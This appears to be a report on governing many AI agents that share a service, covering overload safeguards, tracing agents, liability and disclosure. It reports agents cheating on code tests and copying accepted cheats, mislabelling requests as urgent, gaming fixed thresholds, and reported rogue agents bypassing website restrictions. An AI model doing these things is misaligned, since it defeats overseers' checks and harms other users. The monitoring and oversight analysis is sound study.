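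Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw these cheats in the record also cheated.

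Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network containing one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without any label. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On one problem, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When they posted warnings, it ended at 12 percent.

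The 44 percent figure is weaker evidence of cause than the team experiments, which changed only what an agent saw. Agents with cheating neighbours may also have been working on a more tempting problem. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though their networks also had a planted cheater. Models differed greatly too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

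These agents were cheating on code, not exceeding quotas, so the percentages don't apply to a shared server. The closest equivalent would be a shared log showing that a routine request labelled "urgent" was served first. A population test should include one agent that mislabels its requests this way, to see whether others copy it. If they do, the operator can keep such requests out of the shared log until it has checked them. Correcting the log later may be less effective. In Vaid's experiments, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent.

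### What to watch after launch

The operator of a live service needs totals for the whole group, since each agent's record can look normal during an overload. The most useful totals are requests received (including retries), requests completed, requests waiting and each deployer's share. If completions fall while requests rise, the service is probably using up capacity on refusing requests. The variance of demand shows whether agents are starting to act alike. If the resource is a stock that can run out, the operator should track the ratio of demand to yield as well as the amount left. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests also watching for a rapid rise in transactions between agents, or for one group of agents taking an abnormal share of a resource.

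That paper and Reid and colleagues both recommend circuit breakers that act in stages. An invented sequence for the hypothetical service might be:

| Stage | Trigger | Action | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 35 requests in the first half of a minute | Delay new routine requests by a random time of up to a minute | Automatic, after a minute |
| Ration | Overload in three of the last five minutes | Give each deployer a max-min fair share, with ten places reserved for urgent work | After ten minutes without an overload |
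| Pause | Fewer than 30 requests completed in a minute when more than 60 arrive | Stop all routine requests and call a person | In steps, once that person has found the cause |

### Choosing a threshold

To see how well the first trigger works, suppose each organisation's 20 agents act together, as in the earlier calculation. Demand is always a multiple of 20, and 18.8 percent of minutes have 80 or 100 requests. Each request arrives at a random moment in the minute. The operator counts the requests that arrive in the first 30 seconds and raises an alarm if the count reaches the threshold.

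| Threshold | False alarms, as a share of normal minutes | Missed overloads, as a share of overloaded minutes | False alarms an hour | Missed overloads an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 17.3% | 1.4% | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| 33 | 10.0% | 3.9% | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| 35 | 4.7% | 9.1% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 37 | 1.8% | 18.1% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.3% | 38.3% | 0.1 | 4.3 |

Almost all the false alarms come from minutes with exactly 60 requests, when 35 or more arrive early. A false alarm delays a few requests that would have fit within capacity, while a missed overload puts at least 20 requests over capacity. A threshold of 33 or 35 is therefore reasonable if the response is as mild as a short delay. A full pause does much more harm, so it needs stronger evidence.

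The right threshold depends on how the agents behave. If all 100 agents chose independently, a threshold of 35 would miss about four in five overloads, but these would exceed capacity by only about two requests on average. If most requests arrived in the first second, a count taken after 30 seconds would come too late. The rationing trigger needs a similar check. If overloads in the example were independent from one minute to the next, chance alone would produce three or more overloads in about 5 percent of five-minute periods.

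### What stock exchanges have learned

Exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US shares briefly lost roughly $1 trillion in value. A fund manager's program was selling futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. It was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-speed traders first bought the contracts, then sold them and traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. An agent that sends more requests when traffic is heavy could create the same kind of loop on a server.

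At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and prices began to recover, even though the program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* notes that exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades. A short pause can evidently break a feedback loop between machines, but an official advisory committee warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

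A separate rule halts the whole US stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The 7 percent rule stopped the market four times in March 2020. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to calm the market. The group was judging its own rules, since it consisted largely of the exchanges that run the system, with trading firms as advisers. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile immediately after reopening, but that the halts also increased trading volume and supported purchases of the hardest-hit shares.

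A possible drawback of halts is the "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to trade before it and so bring it on. The evidence from March 2020 is mixed. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold, but cautioned that it was hard to know what would have happened without a threshold. Bad news could also have made prices fall faster. On 16 March the market hit the threshold one second after opening, which left almost no time for a rush.

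Four halts within ten days are too few to settle the question, and AI agents may behave differently from traders. An agent with a deadline has a reason to send its requests early if it expects a pause. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the triggers secret so that agents can't game them, whereas the exchanges publish theirs. As with penalties, a reasonable compromise is to publish the stages but not the exact numbers. The operator can also count requests sent just before a pause against the deployer's next quota, so that agents gain less by rushing. To measure how much knowing the threshold makes agents rush, the operator can tell them about it in half of its test runs.

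### When the safeguards cause trouble

Human reviewers can easily receive more alarms than they can handle. A threshold of 35 produces about 12.5 alarms an hour, ten of them correct. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, they would occupy more than two people full time. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated approvals wear reviewers down until they agree by reflex, and that people tend to trust automated outputs too much. Software should therefore handle the slowing stage without human review, and the operator should call a person only for serious or unfamiliar cases. The operator can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by occasionally inserting a known fault.

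A pause can also hurt people who depend on the service. If one of the five organisations uses its agents to pass on hospital alerts, stopping every request could do more harm than the overload. *Distributional AGI Safety* limits even its most drastic measure to "non-essential" activity. Deployers should agree in advance which tasks continue during a pause, and have a way to do them without the service. They should also make sure stopping an agent stops any agents it has started, since Reid and colleagues point out that these can otherwise keep running unnoticed.

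The restart can be more dangerous than the original overload. Suppose the service normally receives 50 requests a minute and pauses for ten minutes. If agents save their requests and send them all as soon as it reopens, 550 arrive in the first minute, including 50 new ones, which is 490 more than the service can handle. If, as assumed earlier, every two surplus requests use as much effort as completing one, the surplus would need about four times the service's capacity, and the service would complete nothing.

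The operator can avoid this by holding requests in a queue and releasing them gradually. If 50 new requests arrive each minute and the system can handle 60, it can clear ten old ones a minute, so a backlog of 500 takes 50 minutes. Letting deployers cancel requests they no longer need would shorten the wait. Several US exchanges used a similar method during the trading halts of March 2020. They queued orders, accepted cancellations, and reopened each share through an auction. All the S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

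Exchanges also rehearse trading halts. The market's data systems are tested four times a year, and the working group recommended that key trading firms join at least one of these tests and confirm that they can process the halt, the restart and the orders that follow. An operator could hold similar drills with its deployers, including a full restart with a realistic backlog.

### Who needs the power to stop agents

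| Governance tier | Who can stop the agents | What to arrange beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | The organisation that owns them all | A named person on duty who can stop agents, withdraw their access to tools and undo pending actions |
| Federated | The operator can stop use of the shared service, and each deployer can stop its own agents | Terms that let the operator act without asking each deployer first, and a way to dispute the decision afterwards |
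| Open | Each deployer can stop its own agents, and each server's operator can refuse requests | Hard limits on each agent's spending and rate of action, and contacts at other operators |

The operator of the hypothetical service should have the power to pause the agents, because only the operator sees total demand. But it can pause them only by refusing their requests. It can't stop an agent from moving to another service and overloading that one, so deployers also need a way to shut their agents down.

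Halting several connected services takes more preparation. In March 2020, the futures exchange learned of each halt on a conference call and then manually stopped trading. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. Agents could send many requests in that minute, so operators of connected services should exchange halt signals automatically.

Reid and colleagues note that operators in open environments have no established forum for coordinating a halt, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt that interrupted other people's work.

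## Tracing agents and deciding who is liable

In May 2026 the Wikidata Query Service, a free tool for searching the database of facts behind Wikipedia, partly failed for almost four days. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation published a statement about AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated. The agents had sent the service hundreds of thousands of queries, made millions of automated requests to the Foundation's other public interfaces and crawled millions of pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the Foundation said this traffic "may have contributed to a partial outage". It did not say the agents caused the outage, and its engineers' records support that caution.

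The outage began on Thursday 7 May. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that half of all outside requests timed out at the peak. The engineers' account, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), describes looking for heavy users in a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia projects. The engineers limited the ones they found, but the outage lasted through the weekend. On Monday they searched the service's full logs and found a scraper (a program that copies data in bulk) that the sample had missed. Timeouts returned to their usual level after they limited it too. The engineers didn't name the scraper's owner, and the Wikimedia Foundation has not said whether it was OpenAI.

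A sample that small can easily miss the cause of an overload. A program that sends 100 very demanding queries has a 46 percent chance of not appearing in it. One that sends 10,000 would appear about 78 times, mixed in with traffic to every Wikimedia site. An operator should therefore keep a complete log of its most demanding requests, even if it can store the log for only a few days.

Finding out who ran the agents took much longer than finding the scraper. The Foundation began investigating after reports that rogue agents had tried to break into other websites, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*. It published its findings 21 weeks after the outage ended, drawing on its own inquiry and on research by the outside groups METR, Transluce and Ruby Hack. In its statement, the Foundation expressed concern about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing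 this activity".

Researchers had to rely on account names and internet addresses to trace about 17,000 suspected agent edits on a German wiki. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that some accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher" and that 98.5 percent of the edits came from Microsoft Azure addresses. Anyone can choose such a name, and many companies rent Azure servers, so visits from internet addresses associated with OpenAI were better evidence. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had used the wiki.

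Even the company that runs the agents may find them hard to trace. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it was reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

### Tools for tracing agents

Programs usually identify themselves with a label on each request, but a program can send a false label or none. The service's operator may then have to block traffic using crude criteria. Novaknown describes a block that Wikimedia engineers applied in January, when scrapers had taken the query service down completely. The block also shut out a user whose program made two requests an hour.

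An agent identifier is a checkable credential that ties requests to their deployer. It usually depends on signed requests. The deployer creates a pair of linked digital keys, gives the public key to a registry and keeps the private key secret. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature from each request's content, time and serial number. The operator looks up the public key and checks that the signature matches. The check fails if anyone alters the request on the way, and if anyone sends a copy later, the operator can detect it from the repeated serial number.

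Agents that start other agents also need delegation records. For example, A might sign a statement that one of its agents may send up to ten requests a minute until Friday. If that agent starts three helpers, it signs a narrower permission for each. The operator can follow the chain from a helper back to A and refuse requests once the helpers together exceed ten a minute.

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint, so it no longer matches the copy in the next entry. The operator could still rewrite everything from that point on, so the deployers should regularly save their own copy of the latest fingerprint.

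| Tool | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which deployer has accepted responsibility for the agent | That nobody has stolen the credential |
| Signed request | Someone with the private key sent exactly this request | That the deployer intended it |
| Registry | Who registered the key | That the registered company has any money |
| Delegation record | Who authorised a helper, and within what limits | Why the helper acted as it did |
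| Tamper-evident log | Nobody changed an entry after others saved the fingerprint | That the entry was true, or that nobody left requests out |

If signing is voluntary, the agents that most need tracing are the least likely to sign their requests. The operator of the hypothetical service can reserve 54 of its 60 places for signed requests, so that unsigned traffic competes for the other six. Wikipedia can't do this as easily, because many of its readers are anonymous. The Foundation instead asked that AI companies' systems behave in a way that website owners "can easily identify", so that the owners can choose how the systems use their sites.

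Identifiers also make it easier to monitor what a deployer does across many services. A registry could reduce that risk by keeping deployers' names sealed until an independent person agrees that an incident has occurred. The operator would still see which requests came from the same deployer, which is all it needs to enforce a quota.

### How well software can find the agent at fault

When several agents work on one task and get it wrong, software can search the transcript for the cause. Researchers call this automated failure attribution, and *RecordRoute* (2026) cites more than a dozen papers on it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error causes the system to fail. Methods are measured by step accuracy, which is how often they find that step, and agent accuracy, which is how often the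 step they pick belongs to the right agent, even if it is the wrong step.

Identifying the faulty step in a failed run is much harder than identifying the faulty agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared methods on Who&When, a collection of failed runs with the faulty agent and step marked. Every method was markedly less accurate at identifying the step than the agent. The paper's own method, EMFA, found the right step most often, but on some of the longer transcripts, both EMFA and the previous best method became less accurate at identifying the agent. Real incidents on a shared service may produce far longer logs than these transcripts.

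The tests also leave out much of what makes real incidents difficult. *BLADE* (2026) compares its method with seven others and gives all eight the whole transcript, but not the correct answer to the task. After an overload, each of the five organisations would hold its own agents' records, and some would have a reason not to share them. An operator can use these methods to decide which records to read first, but should not fine anyone on their output alone.

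An overload may have no decisive error to trace. *DCFA* (2026) describes the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. If 72 agents each send one request to a service that can handle 60, removing any single request still leaves 71. No agent made a decisive error by this definition, so even perfect tracing software could not identify one.

### Three ways to divide an overload

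The operator can still ask how much each organisation contributed. In the earlier example, the five organisations send 30, 20, 10, 8 and 4 requests a minute, which is 12 more in total than the service can handle. The table divides those 12 requests among the organisations, first according to use and then according to how far each exceeded its max-min fair share, which was 19 requests a minute for A and B. It also shows whose absence would have prevented the overload.

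| Organisation | Requests sent | Excess divided by use | Requests left without it | Would its absence have prevented the overload? | Use above fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5.0 | 42 | Yes | 11 |
| B | 20 | 3.3 | 52 | Yes | 1 |
| C | 10 | 1.7 | 62 | No | 0 |
| D | 8 | 1.3 | 64 | No | 0 |
| E | 4 | 0.7 | 68 | No | 0 |

Dividing liability by use requires only a count of requests, not agreement on what a fair share is. It also reflects that all 72 requests took up capacity. However, E is liable even though it sent only four requests, and it could have avoided liability only by sending none. The rule is also a weak deterrent. If A sends one request fewer, the excess falls by one, but A's part of it falls only from 5.0 to about 4.5.

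Asking whose absence would have prevented the harm is close to the ordinary legal test of causation. The test works well when one organisation is plainly responsible, but it can give perverse results when several are. If C had sent 30 requests instead of 10, the excess would have been 32, and no single organisation's absence would have prevented it, so nobody would be liable for a much worse overload. A could also escape liability by splitting into three companies that send ten requests each. The service would still overload without any one of them, so only B would be liable. Courts in some countries relax the test when several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm, but they then need another way to divide the damages.

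Charging for use above the fair share avoids both results, provided the operator knows which companies belong together. The charges always add up to the excess, because the fair shares add up to capacity. Each request A held back would reduce its liability by one full request. With five organisations sharing 60 places equally, one that sends no more than 12 requests owes nothing, whatever the others do.

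But A can't know its exact share when it sends its requests, because the share depends on what everyone else wants that minute. B could easily have gone one request over without being careless. Like the fair shares themselves, the rule also doesn't account for how urgent the requests were, and it benefits A if A splits its account. If A registers as two companies that send 15 requests each, its combined part of the excess falls from 11 to about 4.7, while B's rises from 1 to 7.3.

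Game theorists might suggest the Shapley value, which averages how much each organisation adds to the excess across all the orders in which the five could arrive. It assigns 3.1 requests each to A and B, 2.6 to C, 2.1 to D and 1.1 to E. A's share is the same as B's, even though A sent ten more requests, because removing either one would eliminate the excess. Customers of A or B are unlikely to accept that as obviously fair.

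When a service's deployers are known, costs are best divided by how much each deployer used above its fair share. This gives deployers the strongest reason to hold back and spares those who stayed within their share. The operator should publish the guaranteed 12 requests in advance and tell deployers the current share as often as it can. Dividing costs by total use suits a common fund for losses too small to argue about.

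### Could an AI agent be liable itself?

All these rules hold a deployer liable. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that this will not always be enough. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which identifies the AI agents themselves as lasting units with consistent goals. The tools above are meant to establish thin identity. Thick identity would let the law penalise or reward the agents directly.

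An invented story set in 2030 illustrates how hard it can be to trace agents and decide who is liable. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in some small, cheap models to examine nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents explain that the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models no longer exist, nobody recognises the copy that approved the connection, and the other systems all report that they stayed within their instructions.

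Thin identity would show which people to question, but those people may all have been reasonably careful. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents make countless decisions that no person reviews, and that checking every one would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They compare this with employment, where the law also punishes the employee because an employer can't foresee or prevent every crime by its staff.

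One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable people would own and AIs would run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate to have any legal effect. The owners would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could pass on limited permissions to others. Anyone harmed by the A-corp could use the certificate to trace the action to the owners.

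Thick identity is supposed to follow from the A-corp's ownership of property. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so the AIs managing an A-corp would have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and to avoid legal damages that would use up its funds. A-corps that did this badly would run out of resources and disappear. In time, the A-corps that remained would behave like single agents that respond to legal penalties.

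The certificates would be useful on a shared service even if the rest of the theory is wrong. A's agents could hold their credits through an A-corp, and the operator could take damages from those credits. Losing credits would give the agents a more direct reason to respond than a fine on their deployer would.

The prediction that AIs would look after their resources is much less certain. In the energy experiment, agents drained a reserve they needed later. Competition between A-corps might eventually favour more careful ones, but the careless ones could do a lot of damage first.

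An A-corp may not have enough money to pay for the harm it causes. Arbel and colleagues would hold the owners responsible if they could reasonably have averted the harm. If they could not have, and an A-corp with $100 causes $1,100 of damage, the victim bears the other $1,000. An owner could exploit this by putting each agent in its own A-corp with very little money. The law would need to set a minimum level of funds or insurance, which human-run companies with the same problem may also need.

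### Fault, strict liability and joint liability

Suppose the overload costs an outside customer $1,200, or $100 for each request above capacity. If the loss is divided in proportion to use above the fair share, A's part is $1,100 and B's is $100. The type of liability determines whether the customer can collect the full $1,200.

Under fault-based liability, the customer has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. That is easy if A ignored a published limit or switched off its rate controls. But if the operator gave the five organisations quotas of 30, 20, 10, 8 and 4, and all of them kept to those quotas, no deployer is at fault. The operator probably is, since it promised 72 places on a service with 60. Fault also becomes harder to prove as agents act with less supervision, because the deployer can often say that it could not have foreseen a particular decision.

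Strict liability removes that defence, because a deployer pays for harm its agents cause however careful it was. It also gives the deployer a reason to run fewer agents, whereas under a fault rule it can run as many as it likes if it runs each one carefully. But some deployers will pay for accidents they could not have prevented, and small ones may give up useful work as a result. Strict liability also doesn't help to trace the agents or divide the $1,200. If the customer still has to prove whose absence would have prevented the overload, the case can fail for the same reason as before.

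Joint liability helps the customer when one of the deployers can't pay. The customer can collect the whole $1,200 from either A or B, and whoever pays can then claim the other's part back. If A is bankrupt, B pays $1,200 for being one request over its share. If each is liable only for its own part, the customer gets $100 from B and loses the rest. In other kinds of cases, some US states make a defendant jointly liable only if its part of the fault exceeds a set level, such as half. Under that rule, B would pay $100.

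Strict liability for use above the fair share is reasonable for the hypothetical service, since deployers can easily limit how many requests their agents send. Full joint liability is too harsh on B, but it makes more sense for companies with the same owner because it removes the benefit of splitting an account.

### Insurance and deposits

An insurer can pay the customer when A has no money, and can give deployers a reason to add rate limits by charging more for agents without them. But insurers rely on their customers not all making claims at once. Suppose each of the five deployers has a 5 percent chance of a large claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, all five will fall in the same year about once in 3.2 million years. If all five deployers use the same model and one flaw triggers every claim, all five will fall in the same year about once in 20 years. Insurers should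 ask which model an agent runs on and limit how many policies depend on the same one.

A simpler option is a deposit that each deployer pays in advance. After an incident, the operator can draw on it without having to sue a company that may be abroad or bankrupt. The size of the deposit should depend on how many requests the deployer may send, so that a charity allowed four requests doesn't have to lock up as much money as a company allowed 30. A deposit covers losses only up to its own size, so it works best for frequent small overloads, with insurance for rare large ones. Someone independent should decide disputed claims, as with appeals against penalties.

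### Duties of the developer, the deployer and the operator

The developer is the company that builds the model or agent. The deployer may be a different company, and each controls things the other can't.

| Party | Before an incident | After an incident | Which losses it should bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests whether agents keep to limits, and builds in support for identifiers | Searches its records and corrects the fault | Those due to a defect that a deployer could not reasonably have found |
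| Deployer | Caps its agents' requests, and keeps delegation records | Stops the agents and preserves the logs | Those due to its agents' use above their share |
| Operator | Promises no more capacity than it has, and logs requests | Gives each deployer the evidence against it | Those due to its own mistakes |

The deployer should normally pay first, because it decides how many agents to run and what to tell them. It can then claim the money back from the developer if, for example, the model exceeded a clear limit. This way, the customer doesn't have to work out whether the instructions or the model caused the harm.

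The Wikidata outage shows how an operator's own systems can add to the harm. The overloaded database applied its request limits to Wikimedia's own updating software as well as to outsiders, so it rejected new data. Six servers kept answering queries with data more than 20 hours old. Novaknown notes that the query service also ran on a database program that its developers had abandoned in 2018. Even if the Foundation could prove that OpenAI's agents overloaded the service, OpenAI could reasonably argue that it should not pay for all of the harm. The Foundation could answer that a charity offering a free service should not have to build it to withstand millions of uninvited requests.

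The five deployers in the example can sign a contract with the operator that sets out their duties, including deposits and a method for dividing losses. Wikimedia's tools are open to everyone, so an agent can use them without its deployer agreeing to pay for anything. The owner of an open site has to rely on general law instead, and must find out who ran the agents before it can make a claim. The Wikimedia Foundation warned that many websites don't have the staff or money to investigate this.

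## What deployers and operators should disclose

After an outage, the Wikimedia Foundation took 21 weeks to publish what it knew about the agents behind some of its unwanted traffic. An operator can investigate faster if it collects a few facts from deployers before their agents start work. Deployers also need to see the operator's rules for sharing resources so they can plan around them. These disclosures are for people and institutions, unlike status messages, which are for agents.

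### What each audience needs

A scheme for the hypothetical service might look like this:

| Information | Operator | Other deployers | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Each deployer's maximum | Rounded total | Each deployer's maximum | Rounded total |
| Model family, version and reasoning setting | Each deployer's | Share of agents on each family | Each deployer's | Share on the most common family |
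| Expected load | Each deployer's average and busiest minute | Rounded total | On request | Nothing |
| Spending limits | The amount, or proof that a limit exists | Nothing | On request | Nothing |
| Instructions on restraint | Exact wording | Nothing | Exact wording | A summary |
| Allocation rules and penalties | Writes them | In full | In full, with trigger values | In full |
| Refused requests | Complete log | Their own, and the total | Complete log | Totals for people and for agents |
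| Incidents | Full report | Reports that affect them | Full report if serious | A summary |

The operator can use the number of agents and the load in the busiest minute to estimate how large a surge could be. Spending limits also cap demand. If a deployer allows its agents a total of $36 a day and each request costs 2 cents, they can buy at most 1,800 requests a day, or 30 a minute for an hour.

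The operator needs the exact wording of the parts of a deployer's prompt that cover limits, retries and deadlines, because agents told to keep trying until they succeed will send more requests when the service is already overloaded. The deployer can withhold the rest of the prompt, which may contain business secrets.

Other deployers need the allocation rules to plan their work, and the refusal figures to see whether the operator is treating them fairly. A regulator can compare reports across services and find risks that no single report shows. For example, if five operators each run a modest number of agents on the same model, one faulty update could disrupt all five services. Members of the public who share a service with agents should be able to find out whether they wait longer than the agents do.

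### Why an operator needs to know the model

In the earlier calculation, each organisation's 20 agents acted together, and the service overloaded in 18.8 percent of minutes. Suppose A, B and C disclose that they use the same model. In the worst case, their 60 agents all act together, while D's and E's agents form separate groups. If each group is active half the time, the service overloads whenever the group of 60 and at least one of the other two are active. This happens in 37.5 percent of minutes (1/2 × 3/4), twice the earlier figure. The average surplus rises from 4.4 requests a minute to 10.

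Deployers should tell the operator which models their agents use. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation can't observe this about other organisations' agents unless their shared agreement requires disclosure. Deployers should include the version and reasoning setting, since both changed how agents behaved in the two-road experiment. They should also give notice, perhaps two weeks, before an upgrade so that the operator can repeat its tests.

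A list of models doesn't replace those tests, because different models can behave alike. In the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, with no rules, pairs of different models had an average collusion score of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model.

### What developers disclose now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of current practice. It covers 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio, as of 31 December 2025. It records 45 fields for each agent, using public information and no testing, and a second researcher checked every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections. Only 23 percent responded, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

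The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Other results bear more directly on shared services:

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The developer published a safety evaluation of the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| No clear statement on how it treats websites' access rules | 16 |
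| Stable identifiers and internet addresses that a website can check | 7 |
| Presents itself to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Signs its requests | 1 |

The operator of an open website therefore can't reliably recognise most of these agents. Nearly all of them ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an operator should expect different deployers to use some of the same models. The operator may not be able to tell which model an agent uses from the product's name, because nine of the 30 let customers choose the model.

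A blank entry means only that the researchers found no public information, and a developer may share more with its business customers. The figures are also nearly a year old. The index covers products rather than deployments, so an operator still has to ask each deployer how many agents it will run and what load to expect.

### Public rules and hidden triggers

Reid and colleagues would keep the triggers for circuit breakers secret, while Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published their rules and sanctions. But the notices that agents received in the market experiment named only the kinds of conduct under review and the penalties, not the numbers that would open a case, so the two positions are closer than they look. The experiment doesn't show what agents would do if they knew those numbers, and the researchers accept that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

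An operator can resolve much of the conflict by disclosing quotas and penalties in advance but withholding its triggers, the points at which it starts to investigate or intervene. Deployers need to know the quotas and penalties, but they can follow the rules without knowing the triggers.

Hiding a fixed trigger may not work for long, however, because a deployer can raise its use a little each day until the operator reacts, and then stay just below that level. Established deployers will know a trigger that new ones have yet to learn.

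*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated what happens when a rule is made more precise. Eighty simulated firms learned by trial and error how much risk to take under a legal limit, and copied profitable rivals. The share of firms that ended up just inside the limit was 36.7 percent under a vague rule and 41.1 percent under a precise, machine-readable one. Harm to consumers was also higher under the precise rule, at 0.202 on the simulation's scale compared with 0.175.

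In another version, the regulator adjusted the rule over time, randomised part of its auditing and checked for actual harm, without increasing the expected number of audits. The share of firms just inside the limit fell to 38.0 percent, and harm fell to 0.177. Most of the reduction in harm came from the harm check. In a smaller set of runs, removing that check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomness raised it only to 0.179.

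The simulation uses invented costs and harms and assumes that firms copy each other more readily when a rule is precise, so the exact sizes of its results mean little. Its harm check is still easy to adapt. An operator can track overload and other users' waiting times, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

How the operator randomises also matters. Suppose it reviews an organisation's urgent requests once they reach a trigger number in an hour, to catch routine work falsely labelled as urgent. The table compares three invented rules.

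| Rule | False labels an hour with no risk of a check | Chance of a check for an honest organisation with 15 urgent requests |
|---|---|---|
| Published trigger of 20 | 19 | 0% |
| Trigger drawn each hour from 11 to 30, with the range published | 10 | 25% |
| Published trigger of 20, plus a check on a random 5% of urgent requests | 0 | 54%, usually of one request |

A random trigger lowers the number of false labels an organisation can safely send from 19 to 10, while random sampling leaves no safe number. Under sampling, an organisation that sends 19 false labels an hour has a 62 percent chance of a check in the first hour and an 86 percent chance within two. Sampling also takes less work: if all five organisations have 15 urgent requests an hour, the operator checks about four requests, compared with about 19 under the random trigger if each review covers all 15 of an organisation's requests.

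The operator should therefore tell deployers that it samples requests, but not which ones it will pick. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) similarly suggests either withholding an exact threshold or adding random checks. A circuit breaker responds to total demand, so sampling can't replace its trigger. The operator can keep the trigger value secret, lodge it with an independent auditor and publish a digital fingerprint of it. If a deployer disputes a pause, the auditor can show that the operator didn't change the value after lodging it.

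Even the operator's own staff may not need every detail. In *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (2017), a tax official worried that auditors who knew a fraud model's inputs and weights would base their investigations on their idea of the model instead of its results.

### Sharing data without helping rivals

Usage data that helps a regulator can also help competitors collude. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how container shipping companies used public announcements to signal future price rises. The European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions.

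Deployers that bid for capacity could use published forecasts and bids in the same way. In the earlier auction, A could lower the price by asking for less, but only if it guessed the other bids correctly. Publishing the bids would remove the guesswork and let A check whether B was keeping to a secret agreement. Usage figures can also reveal business plans, such as a product launch that B is testing for at night.

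Publishing only totals helps, but it can still expose a small deployer. If the published load rises from 68 to 72 requests a minute on the day E joins, everyone can work out that E sends four. Rounding to the nearest ten hides the change, because both totals become 70. The operator can also publish on fixed dates, so that a new total doesn't coincide with one deployer's arrival.

Delaying disclosure protects plans that will soon be public anyway, such as B's launch. It does less to prevent collusion if demand hardly changes from month to month, because old figures are still a good guide to new ones. To stop a deployer from rewriting its figures during the delay, the operator can ask for a digital fingerprint of them at the start. The deployer should include a long random number with the figures when computing the fingerprint. Otherwise a rival could work out the figures by trying every plausible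 value until one matched.

Some data, including each deployer's bids and complete logs, should go only to a regulator or an independent auditor. This keeps the detail an investigator needs, but it works only if the recipient has the staff to read the data and can keep it secure.

Cryptography can sometimes prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent proving that it has sufficient funds without showing its account balance. The agent's bank could sign a statement of the balance. The agent's software would then compute a proof that the signed figure is at least $1,000, and the operator could check the proof using the bank's public key. The proof doesn't rule out that the agent has promised the same money to someone else. Repeated proofs can also reveal more than intended. If the agent can prove that it has $1,000 but not $2,000, the operator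 can infer that the balance is between those amounts.

People or fixed software should handle these disclosures. According to Reid and colleagues, agents told to withhold private information routinely reveal it, for example while justifying their actions.

### A model incident report

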